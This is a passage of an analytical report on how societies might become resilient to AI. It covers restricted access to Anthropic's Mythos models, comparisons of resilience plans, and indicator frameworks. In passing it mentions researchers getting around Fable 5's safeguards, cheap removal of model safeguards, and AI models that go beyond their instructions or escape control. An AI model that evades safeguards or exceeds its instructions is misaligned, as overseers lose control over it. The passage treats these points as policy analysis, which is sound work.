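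None of this predicts who will lose a job. Exposure may lead an employer to cut staff, or it may make the same staff more productive. The index ranks workers against one another, so there will always be a bottom quarter, however well or badly everyone could cope. It also scores occupations rather than individuals, so a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company may find it harder to cope than the occupation's high score suggests.

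The index's most serious limitation is that it is a less reliable guide to a large wave of job losses than to a modest one. The evidence behind it comes mainly from local job losses, after which people could move into related work. If AI took over many kinds of office work at once, a secretary's skills might transfer only to other jobs that were also disappearing.

Manning and colleagues suggest using it to target help and to collect better data on the workers who may need that help most. A billion dollars comes to about $27 each if it is divided among the 37.1 million most exposed workers, but $164 each if it goes only to the 6.1 million. Help targeted by occupation alone would still miss the architect.

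### Early access to AI models that find software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic had to choose who could use Claude Mythos Preview for defence. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the company instead gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

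#### The case for restricting access

Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, gave this concern some support, judging the model a major advance in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, and defenders need longer because they have to write, test and install each repair.

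Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse. The early months were therefore an adaptation buffer, which the partners were the first to use.

The beneficiaries far outnumbered the partners. Anyone with an iPhone is safer when Apple repairs a flaw, and small companies everywhere rely on Linux. When Anthropic added partners in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people they serve makes sense if the aim is to protect as many as possible, but it has the same weakness as the average in the power-cut example. It can overlook a clinic that runs unusual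 software from a small supplier, just as the average can overlook the outlying farms.

#### Complaints from those left out

European banks complained early about their lack of access to Mythos. In late April, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access, although JPMorgan had it and four other large American banks reportedly did too. Banking Exchange reported that the European Commission wanted a way for European banks to test their defences with the model, amid concern that American firms would learn of flaws first. Payment Expert (2026) expected the partners' findings to reach the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Those findings might help banks that use the same software as a partner, but they can't reveal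 flaws in programs that only those banks use.

The complaint persisted into July. Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that very few banks in Britain had access and that most of those were the British arms of American lenders. Harriet Rees, an adviser to the British government on AI in banking, concluded that Britain needed to build its own AI. But Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access but that limiting it was right for the time being, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

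Others worried more about who chose the organisations on the list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. Axios also points out that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals. This commercial motive is a reason to want someone without a stake in the outcome to check the companies' choices, though it doesn't refute the security case for selective access.

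#### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with partners and the US government |
| 12 June | Nobody could use the new Mythos 5 | The US government, by an order on foreign nationals |
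| 26 June | A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 | The US government, which approved the release |
| By mid-July | The first organisations outside the US received Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |
| 6 October | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

The June order shows how suddenly a second party can start deciding who has access to a model. After learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 too, although the order did not affect older models.

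Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent and fair process set out in law. The request is reasonable, and people outside Project Glasswing could fairly ask something similar of a company that chooses whose software to secure first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the October programme six months after the launch. If the company's June forecast was right, other developers will have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027. The launch partners would then have had 8 to 14 months to prepare, compared with 2 to 8 months for a bank that first gained access in October.

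#### The cost of using it

Price has become less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 for a later model in the same class, which vetted defenders can apply to use.

Repairing what the model finds is the greater expense. Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*, reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to join some 3,000 of its own technical staff who were already fixing flaws that AI models had uncovered. A small clinic with the same access would get a list of flaws but have nobody to repair them.

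Anthropic acknowledges that checking, reporting and repairing flaws has become the bottleneck, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. SecurityWeek describes grants for repairing open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also covers building the model into existing security tools. The clinic would probably benefit more from a supplier who makes the repairs than from its own access to the model.

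### The objection that resilience shifts the burden

Many social scientists distrust the language of resilience. As Meerow and Newell summarise the objection, if a government treats floods or layoffs as inevitable and asks people to cope, the people harmed also have to do the adjusting, and nobody deals with the cause. Some critics connect this with governments' efforts to give up responsibilities. Brown found that the resilience programmes of major international organisations supported business as usual. MacKinnon and Derickson would replace "resilience" with "resourcefulness", meaning the capacity of marginalised communities to change society and bring about the future they want.

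The four components of Manning and Aguirre's index describe workers and the places where they work, but leave out the employers who decide whether to replace them. That is reasonable for an index of workers' capacity, though a careless government could easily read it as a list of workers' shortcomings. It might then offer secretaries training courses without asking anything of their employers.

Shifting the burden can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose an employer would save $50,000 by replacing a clerk with software, and the clerk would lose $70,000 in earnings before finding equally good work. If the clerk bears the loss, the employer goes ahead, although together they end up $20,000 worse off. If the employer had to cover the loss, the clerk would keep the job. Farmers who let phosphorus run into a lake that others use have a similar incentive.

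A claim about resilience that says who benefits, who bears the cost and who decides makes it hard to hide a shift of costs onto other people. "Office workers will be resilient to automation" sounds like good news, but it could describe the same plan as "Employers will decide when to automate and will keep the savings, and clerks will live on their own money until they find other work." A reader of the longer version can ask whether employers or taxpayers should pay instead.

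This reply is convincing but incomplete, because exposing an unfair arrangement doesn't end it. Managers at Lake Mendota recognised pollution from the land as a problem years before they offered to pay a substantial share of farmers' costs. Carpenter and colleagues say that lakes rarely recover partly because environmental advocates and the farming and property development lobbies have unequal political power.

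Sometimes it also makes sense for the people at risk to do the adjusting. Households are better placed than a city to keep drinking water in their kitchens, for example. The city can still pay for the containers and deliver them to people who can't carry them home.

### Disagreement and people not yet born

Beneficiaries often want different things, and a vote may not settle the matter. Suppose a town has to choose between faster repairs for most people, better protection for the worst-off, and lower bills. Its residents fall into three groups of equal size:

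| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Repairs | Protection | Bills |
| Pensioners | Protection | Bills | Repairs |
| Tenants | Bills | Repairs | Protection |

Suppose two-thirds of a town prefer repairs to protection, two-thirds prefer protection to lower bills, and two-thirds prefer lower bills to repairs. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. If the town votes on two options and the winner then faces the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair comes first, so the person who sets the agenda in effect decides the outcome. People therefore learn very little from hearing that the community chose a goal unless they also know how it chose.

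Future people can't vote. Both of Meerow and Newell's plans for Los Angeles focused on present residents, and the flood plan used current risk estimates and didn't allow for climate change. People who move to the city in 2060 will live with whatever risk the plan leaves.

Economists usually account for the future in decisions with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for every year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit of $100 in thirty years is worth $23 today, and at 1% it is worth $74. Some Australian graziers would have had to keep fewer sheep for years in order to burn off the shrubs on their land. Carpenter and colleagues found that on some land the wool they would give up was worth more than the discounted value of the extra wool later. Those graziers were better off financially leaving the shrubs, regardless of what the next generation might have preferred.

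Nobody knows what later generations will want, so one cautious approach is to leave them able to choose. Carpenter and colleagues recommend favouring actions that people can reverse. The restrictive grazing leases had something of this effect, because protecting the soil preserved later generations' options. Similarly, when a benefits agency keeps enough caseworkers to decide claims by hand, today's taxpayers pay so that future claimants can still get rid of the software.

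## What current AI resilience plans name and what they leave out

Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and governments have published plans for making society resilient to AI. Nearly all name a threat, but few specify whose losses count, and almost none gives a date or level of damage at which the plan would have failed. The documents have different purposes, so not all of them need to answer every question. A research framework can leave the figures to whoever applies it, but omitting them is harder to justify in a programme that spends money.

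### From development to impact

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues give the most systematic method in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They compare AI policy with climate policy, which can cut emissions or adjust society to a warmer climate. Most work on the risks of advanced AI resembles cutting emissions, because it tries to control which capabilities companies develop and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on adaptation, which takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the resulting harm.

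They expect control at the source to become less effective. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Governments would struggle to supervise ever smaller developers, and anyone with a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Control can also block legitimate uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology with terrorists may refuse students too.

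Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends fraudulent messages tailored to particular people.

| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a capable general-purpose model | Changing what the model can do |
| Diffusion | The model becomes available to criminals | Restricting who can use it |
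| Use | A criminal uses it to write messages to a firm's staff | Avoidance: making staff names and contact details hard to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into confidential files | Defence: training staff, flagging suspicious messages, requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys an arms maker's designs, and more people die | Remedy: planting false documents among the real ones |

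Only avoidance, defence and remedy count as adaptation. A small calculation with invented figures shows how they combine. If a firm receives *N* fraudulent messages a year, a share *p* of them succeed and each success costs *L*, the expected yearly loss is

*N* × *p* × *L*

With 1,000 messages, a 2% success rate and a cost of $50,000 per success, the firm loses $1 million. If avoidance cuts the number of messages by 30%, defence halves the success rate and remedy cuts the cost of each success by 40%, the loss falls to $210,000. Defence alone would cut it to $500,000, remedy alone to $600,000 and avoidance alone to $700,000.

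The formula leaves out losses to anyone but the firm. Avoidance on its own saves the firm $300,000 because 300 fewer messages arrive. If the criminals send those messages to a smaller firm where 10% succeed, the smaller firm loses $1.5 million. Measures at different points in the chain also protect different people. Staff training mostly protects the arms maker, while false documents mostly protect the soldiers and civilians whom the stolen designs would endanger, even though the arms maker has to plant them.

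Bernardi and colleagues advise fixing a specific use, harm or impact and then working out the other steps. They do this for election manipulation, terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, so the disturbance is much clearer than in most plans. They give less guidance on who should benefit, asking only that a description of a threat take into account the interests and views of all relevant stakeholders. The framework could say more about them. For example, it mentions that people who lose their jobs to AI could receive more in compensation than they used to earn.

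#### Resilience as the capacity to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They acknowledge that "resilience" has other standard meanings. Theirs is the capacity to adapt, which differs from the amount of disturbance a system can withstand. A country with excellent analysts and a fast-moving parliament might adapt to a new kind of attack within a year but still lose the use of its hospitals on the first day. Another might keep its hospitals running that day with spare staff and paper records but never change anything afterwards.

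The capacity to adapt depends heavily on speed. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks AI can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in the 18 months a country might need to complete the cycle and put new defences in place. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies release their most capable systems in stages to give society more time.

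They also warn that some harm may be irreversible if society responds late. Their example is a major disruption to the labour market, which could cause so much discontent and instability that it would be harder to deal with than automation would have been in its early stages.

### Pairing measures with risks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. It defines societal resilience broadly, as the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from such AI. Doing well on one of these abilities doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. In the earlier comparison, South Hospital recovered quickly but could absorb less than North Hospital, so an assessment has to report each ability separately.

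Bengio and colleagues pair measures with risks, which is more useful for planning. They match screening of synthetic DNA orders to biological threats, incident response plans to cyberattacks, media literacy courses to AI-generated content, and human oversight to systems that are unreliable or hard to control. The pairs make it clear that a measure against one risk, such as media literacy courses, doesn't prepare a government for another, such as a pandemic.

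They also examine a broader range of risks than most plans do. The misuse risks are criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Reliability problems are a form of technical failure, and loss of control includes misalignment. The remaining risks are effects on the labour market (displacement) and on human autonomy (human agency).

They also find that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. A pairing shows what a measure is for but not how well it works. Suppose suppliers that handle 80% of DNA orders screen them for dangerous sequences. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen can order from one of those, so screening might stop far fewer than 80% of attempts. It would stop more if attackers were careless or if the law required every supplier to screen.

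Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A sensible response is for governments to start with an untested measure but decide in advance when to check it and what result would lead them to drop it. The *International AI Safety Report* does not make policy recommendations, so governments have to make those decisions themselves.

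### Two lists with the same name

OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation both published documents about "AI resilience" in 2026, but the subjects they cover under that name don't overlap. The Foundation's programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). The company's policy agenda uses the heading "AI resilience in a changing world" for AI literacy, workforce change and deepfakes (OpenAI, 2026).

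| Subject | In the Foundation's programmes | In the company's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Resilience | Safety |
| Cybersecurity | Resilience | Safety |
| Safety of AI models | Resilience | Safety |
| Young people | Resilience | Safety |
| Jobs and economic change | A separate programme | Resilience |
| AI literacy | Not listed | Resilience |
| Deepfakes | Not listed | Resilience |

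Zaremba regards economic effects as part of resilience in a broader sense and says the Foundation separated them because of their scale. OpenAI itself also uses the term inconsistently. Under "Safety", its agenda calls for a "resilience plan across government" to deal with threats to national security and public safety. Five days before publishing the agenda, it had used "societal resilience" in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which is about giving vetted developers and US government partners an AI model to prepare for biological threats.

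All of these subjects may deserve attention, but grouping them under one term makes it hard for others to act on. A legislator who hears that OpenAI supports "AI resilience" could reasonably vote for school courses, genetic sequencing or portable benefits for workers.

#### Who and what the two documents protect

Zaremba names some beneficiaries. Large companies can spend heavily on their own security, so the Foundation expects to focus on important organisations with fewer resources, which would struggle to deploy defences as quickly. These could include the village clinic that has a list of flaws and nobody to fix them. However, Zaremba doesn't specify which organisations the Foundation will help or what they should be able to withstand. In at least one area, the disturbance is broader than AI, since OpenAI's update on the Foundation includes natural disease outbreaks as well as those AI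 makes possible. This is reasonable because early warning is useful whatever the origin of the disease.

Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added hydrants, insulated wires, building codes and independent testing. The comparison is a better argument for requiring specific resilience claims than for a general programme. A building code requires a wall to withstand a standard fire for an hour, for example, rather than just to be "resilient to fire", and a laboratory can test this by burning a sample.

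The company's agenda names more groups of people: students, teachers, families, workers, small businesses and artists. It also contains one of the few provisions in any of these plans that would let particular people refuse or delay AI. It proposes that teachers stay central to classroom decisions and set the pace at which schools adopt AI. This would be a modest protection of human agency, but office workers would get no similar say over the pace of change. They would get training and, under a more ambitious programme, possibly new safety nets.

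Few of the documents address who should pay. OpenAI made further resilience proposals in a separate paper on industrial policy. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that they would tie the company more deeply into economic and physical infrastructure at governments' expense. A commercial interest in a proposal is a good reason to ask whether a cheaper measure that doesn't involve AI would protect the same people, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

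### What the $25 billion covers

The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment covers both resilience and disease research, as Zaremba and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025) make clear, though some press reports describe it as money for resilience alone. The Foundation has not published a split, so resilience could receive $2 billion or $20 billion without breaking the commitment. There is also no firm timetable. Zaremba expected the Foundation to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year, and at $1 billion a year, $25 billion would last 25 years.

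When Zaremba wrote, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of its total commitment. It had announced $100 million for work on disease in April 2026. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). Neither resilience nor disease work has received much of the money yet, so these early figures are a poor guide to the eventual split.

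SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes one resilience grant that is specific enough to check. The $17.2 million goes to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. It reads the genetic material in a sample without deciding beforehand which germs to look for, so it may detect an engineered germ that nobody knew to look for. Within a year, it aims to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It will also extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities.

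Eleven days could matter a great deal. If the number of infections doubled every three days, it would grow about 13-fold in that time:

2^(11/3) ≈ 12.7

If it doubled every ten days, it would only about double. Either way, SecureBio acknowledges that detection is worthwhile only if it is fast enough to trigger an effective response, and that protecting a whole country would take far more money. The grant therefore specifies a period and a target only for detection. A complete claim would also name the people who should stay healthy and those who would act on the warning.

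OpenAI's spending is separate from the Foundation's. In September 2026, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access to the company's security models, along with training, technical support and partnerships, to help protect essential services. It is fairly clear what the programme is meant to protect and from what. But a water company that builds its defences around a subsidised product will face a new cost if the subsidy ends, so a resilience claim based on this programme should include the subsidy's end date and the price afterwards.

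### Britain's defences and the IMF's index

Britain has begun to put more emphasis on defences. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that testing AI models was good but "clearly insufficient", and that countries had to "harden and build" their defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Narayan named three concerns: cyberattacks, biochemical threats and AI models that go beyond their instructions. The minister did not include displacement, and listed job creation among AI's benefits.

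These were answers at a party conference, where nobody would expect a duration or a level of failure. Spending is better evidence of what the government has decided. In October it put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. Up to two-thirds of the combined £300 million would therefore be usable for AI analysis but not for masks, air filters or nurses. That may suit a laboratory, but counting the whole sum as money for protecting the public would be misleading.

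The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index compares how ready countries are to adopt AI, although its name suggests resilience. It covers 174 economies and combines scores for digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore, Denmark and the United States ranked near the top.

Some of what the index measures would also help in a crisis. Skilled workers can change jobs more easily, and a good legal system can hold suppliers to account. But readiness to adopt AI can reduce resilience if it leads people to depend on AI. A country with fast networks and skilled engineers could score highly even if, like the benefits agency that cut its caseworkers, it could no longer decide claims by hand. A poorer country with slow networks might score badly but still have plenty of staff who can. To assess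 how well its society would cope, a government needs a tool designed for that purpose, such as the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework.

### The plans side by side

The entries below quote each plan's wording where it is short enough. "None" means that the plan sets no date or level for society's resilience, even if it contains other dates and figures.

| Plan | System | Disturbance | Beneficiaries | Period | Level of failure |
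|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Depends on the threat, such as elections or infrastructure | Named: "a specific use, harm, or impact" | In general terms: "all relevant stakeholders" | None; the user fixes "a given level of diffusion" | None; possible units include "lives lost" |
| Bengio and colleagues | Society in general | Named by type: "malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks" | Society in general | None | None |
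| OpenAI Foundation's programme, as described by Zaremba | Partly named: "our world's critical systems" | Named by type, such as "engineered pandemics" | Partly named: "young people" and organisations that are "less resourced" | None; money will come "in the years ahead" | None |
| Resilience part of the agenda by OpenAI | Schools, the labour market and online content | Partly named: "a world where AI is ubiquitous" and "harmful deepfakes" | Named by group: "students, teachers, families, and communities", and workers | None | None |
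| Narayan's statement, reported by Ahmed | "our organizations and lives" | Named by type: "cybersecurity risks", "biochemical risk" and disobedient models | The public in general | None | None |
| IMF index | A national economy | None | Not specified | None | None |
| Grant to SecureBio | Detection of outbreaks | Named: pathogens that "could spread widely before detection" | Not specified | "Over the next year" | A result that takes longer than "three days" |

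Plans are most specific about the disturbance, probably because fear of a particular threat prompted people to write them, but none specifies its size. "Cybersecurity risks" could mean one locked computer or a month without electricity. The SecureBio grant is the only entry with both a time period and a measurable target, because someone had to agree on what the money would buy.

Ordinary technical failure gets little attention outside the *International AI Safety Report*. Zaremba mentions reliability as part of model safety, and Bernardi and colleagues allow for accidents, but none of their worked examples involves a simple fault. This omission matters because measures against attackers can make faults more damaging, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage.

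### Where a loose term helps

The best defence of these plans is Brand and Jax's point that a loose term helps different groups work together. They call resilience a "boundary object", a term that each group can adapt to its own needs while all of them still recognise it as shared.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives this argument some support. Its advisory panel included nominees from China, India, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and many other countries. These countries are unlikely to agree on one plan for protecting power grids, but their nominees could advise on a shared account of the evidence, partly because the panel did not have to endorse any policy. Narayan similarly hopes to bring countries together when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, but the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to global rules. Such a group may be willing to sign only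 a broad commitment to resilience.

Loose aims can also attract a wide range of applicants. In August 2026, OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than 400 applications for grants to help ensure that advances in AI benefit everyone, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative received a grant for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) lists the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation among the other recipients. These three groups differ sharply on economic policy. This is only weak evidence of cooperation, since organisations can share a funder without working together.

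Brand and Jax also recognise that a boundary object can hide conflicts, because people may agree on the word while wanting incompatible things. The conflict then reappears when they have to share out money.

#### Dividing a fund

Suppose a government sets aside $100 million for "AI resilience" and receives four applications:

| Application | Cost |
|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws in rural clinics | $40 million |
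| Testing wastewater for new diseases | $60 million |
| Supporting office clerks who lose their jobs | $70 million |
| Teaching AI literacy in schools | $50 million |

All four fit the description, and together they cost $220 million. The fund could pay for the clinics and the wastewater tests, or for the clinics and the schools with $10 million left over, but the word "resilience" gives no reason to prefer either. Officials will still choose, perhaps by favouring whoever applied first or has the best contacts. The applicants who lose can't show that the choice was wrong, because nobody specified whom the fund was meant to protect.

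If the government had instead set out to keep rural emergency care running through a three-day cyberattack, the clinics would clearly come first. The clerks might object, with good reason, that the government should have put them first, but it would have made that choice openly.

#### Judging success

A vague programme is also hard to evaluate. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help, and a programme halves it to 1%. The chance of five years without such a pandemic is then

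0.99⁵ ≈ 95%

Without the programme, the chance of five pandemic-free years would have been 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Five such years are therefore almost equally likely whether or not the programme works, so they are weak evidence of success. One pandemic would not prove failure either.

SecureBio's target avoids this problem, since anyone with access to its records can check next year whether results arrive within three days. But meeting the target would not show that anybody was safer, because the warning might reach a health department with no staff to respond.

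Precise targets also have drawbacks. A funder who insists on measurable targets may favour faster laboratory results over people's influence over decisions, which is harder to measure, even if that influence matters more. Early targets can also fix attention on the wrong threat. A funder can reduce both problems by accepting rougher targets in some areas and reviewing them often. A programme to protect claimants' agency might start by promising that a person will review every appeal against a refused claim within a month, then change the promise a year later if most claimants turn out not to know they can appeal.

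## Turning a named claim into indicators and tests

SecureBio can check its three-day target by timing its own results. Most resilience claims are harder to check, because nobody sees how much a system can withstand until a disturbance hits it. To find out sooner, people need indicators (measurable stand-ins for resilience) and tests that imitate the disturbance.

Take an invented county whose emergency dispatch centre serves six districts. AI software listens to each incoming call, works out where the caller is and passes the call to a free call taker. The county claims that no district will go without answered calls for more than 30 minutes. Turning that claim into evidence takes six steps:

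1. State the claim.
2. Draw the causal chain from the disturbance to the harm.
3. Choose indicators that rise or fall with resilience.
4. Set the level of failure.
5. Run a test.
6. Revise the claim, the system or both.

### From the claim to a causal chain

The county's claim is false as it stands, because a storm that brought down every phone line would cut off all six districts for days. The claim specifies a system and a level of failure but no disturbance, an omission the fill-in form would have shown. The county therefore adds two disturbances, ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays) and the sudden loss of its AI provider. Such a loss is plausible, since Anthropic suspended two models for all users in June 2026 to comply with a government order.

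The county then lists the steps by which each disturbance would leave callers without an answer. For example, ransomware locks the main routing system, and calls stop reaching the call takers. Staff need about 5 minutes to notice, 5 to decide to switch to the backup and 10 to start it, so the county can expect a gap of about 20 minutes. It can also see from these steps that an alarm that caught the fault at once would shorten the gap by 5 minutes, while hiring more call takers wouldn't help.

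Causal chains often end too soon. The county's chart ends in a box labelled "backup system" and leaves out what the backup depends on. It also treats an answered call as a success, although a caller gets no help if the ambulance goes to the wrong address.

### Choosing indicators

An indicator is useful only if it changes when resilience changes. The county could track how many call takers can route calls by hand, which is a slow variable that will probably fall as staff get used to the software. It could also count its backup systems, but that number can rise without making callers any safer.

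Counting the county's routing systems doesn't show how often they will all be down at once. Suppose the county has two systems, and each fails on 1% of days. If they fail independently, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each system's failures come from a provider that both use, both will be down on about 0.5% of days, or almost twice a year.

People may also raise the number without improving the ability it is meant to measure. A one-hour course would quickly increase the count of "trained" call takers, even if few of them could route calls during a real emergency.

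#### Indicators for a country

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators for a whole country. They borrow from disaster research, where assessors often have to judge resilience before a shock and with few records of earlier shocks. They first define the qualities that should affect the outcome, then pick measurable proxies for each. They apply this method to two risks, both forms of misuse.

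| Quality | Meaning | Possible indicators for cyberattacks | Possible indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm | Use of internet banking; share of businesses that suffer attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality |
| Coping capacity | Means to absorb a shock, respond and recover in its immediate aftermath | Number of security professionals; how widely people install patches | Stockpiles of medicines; training for emergency crews |
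| Adaptive capacity | Policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of DNA orders; long-term health planning |

"Adaptive capacity" here describes a society's policies, whereas in Manning and Aguirre's index it describes workers. Coping capacity includes both absorbing a shock and recovering from it, which an assessment should report separately.

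Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity can overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is a background weakness that also limits the response to an attack. They considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing in response, but decided this would be too hard to measure. The overlap would matter most if someone added up the scores, because the same shortage could be counted twice.

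They also considered loss of control over AI but left it out because the definitions were not yet good enough for an assessment. A country could therefore do well on every indicator and still be unprepared for a misaligned system or a failed AI provider.

#### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data, and gave no overall score. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% had experienced cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5%. Australia also did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale. The trial suggested that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, training for chemical and biological attacks, and government cybersecurity.

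Some of the proxies are weak. The trial estimates the supply of cybersecurity professionals from the 1.8 million Australian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, though many of those developers presumably do no security work. One of the entries on planning for chemical and biological attacks is a grade of B−, which Claude gave after comparing Australia's arrangements with a NATO standard. A high rate of reported cyberattacks is also ambiguous, because businesses that monitor their networks well notice more attacks.

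The larger difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had no definition of "resilient enough" and no scores for other countries, and many of their sources were themselves rankings. Australia ranked second in the world for disease surveillance and reporting, but it could still be unprepared if no country is well prepared.

Planners can set a baseline once they specify the size of the disturbance. At 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, a city of one million has 2,500 beds. If patients already occupy 85% of them, 375 are free. That is enough for an attack that hospitalizes 300 people but far too few for one that hospitalizes 1,000.

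National figures can also hide large differences within a country. In Australia, 70% of businesses reported taking measures to prevent cyberattacks, but only 15% of government entities met the cybersecurity requirements that applied to them in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, since taking some preventive measure is easier than meeting a full set of requirements, but a single national score for "cybersecurity practice" would hide the gap. Even at 70%, a hospital that relies on five businesses has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five have taken precautions, assuming each business's chance is independent of the others.

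When indicators are combined into one score, the result depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose country A scores 90 for detecting outbreaks and 30 for treating patients, while country B scores 55 for both. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If treatment counts twice as much as detection, B leads 55 to 50. Gandhi and colleagues want the people affected to help decide which risks to include and prioritize, and by the same reasoning those people should help set the weights.

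Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be in different countries, though they recommend treating the framework only as a preliminary input to a broader assessment. The results could justify extra protection where a country is weak. Using them to relax safeguards where a country is strong is riskier, because a criminal there can attack a hospital anywhere.

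#### Indicators for a company

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) shift the framework's focus from a society's ability to withstand AI to how a company that supplies AI agents strengthens or weakens that ability. They took most of their 16 indicators from practices that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends for managing the risks of AI agents.

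| Quality | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | How widely and in what critical settings customers use the agents; how much agents may do without approval; whether the company describes them as workers; limits on their use |
| Coping capacity | Ways to halt agents; records of what they do; human review of high-risk decisions; repair of or compensation for harm |
| Adaptive capacity | Verifiable identities for agents; public reports of incidents; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; tests of capabilities; attacks by outside testers; defensive tools for others; controls for customers |

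Simons and colleagues tried the indicators on Microsoft, partly because it publishes unusually detailed documents about AI governance, so gaps found even there would be more informative. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 excerpts.

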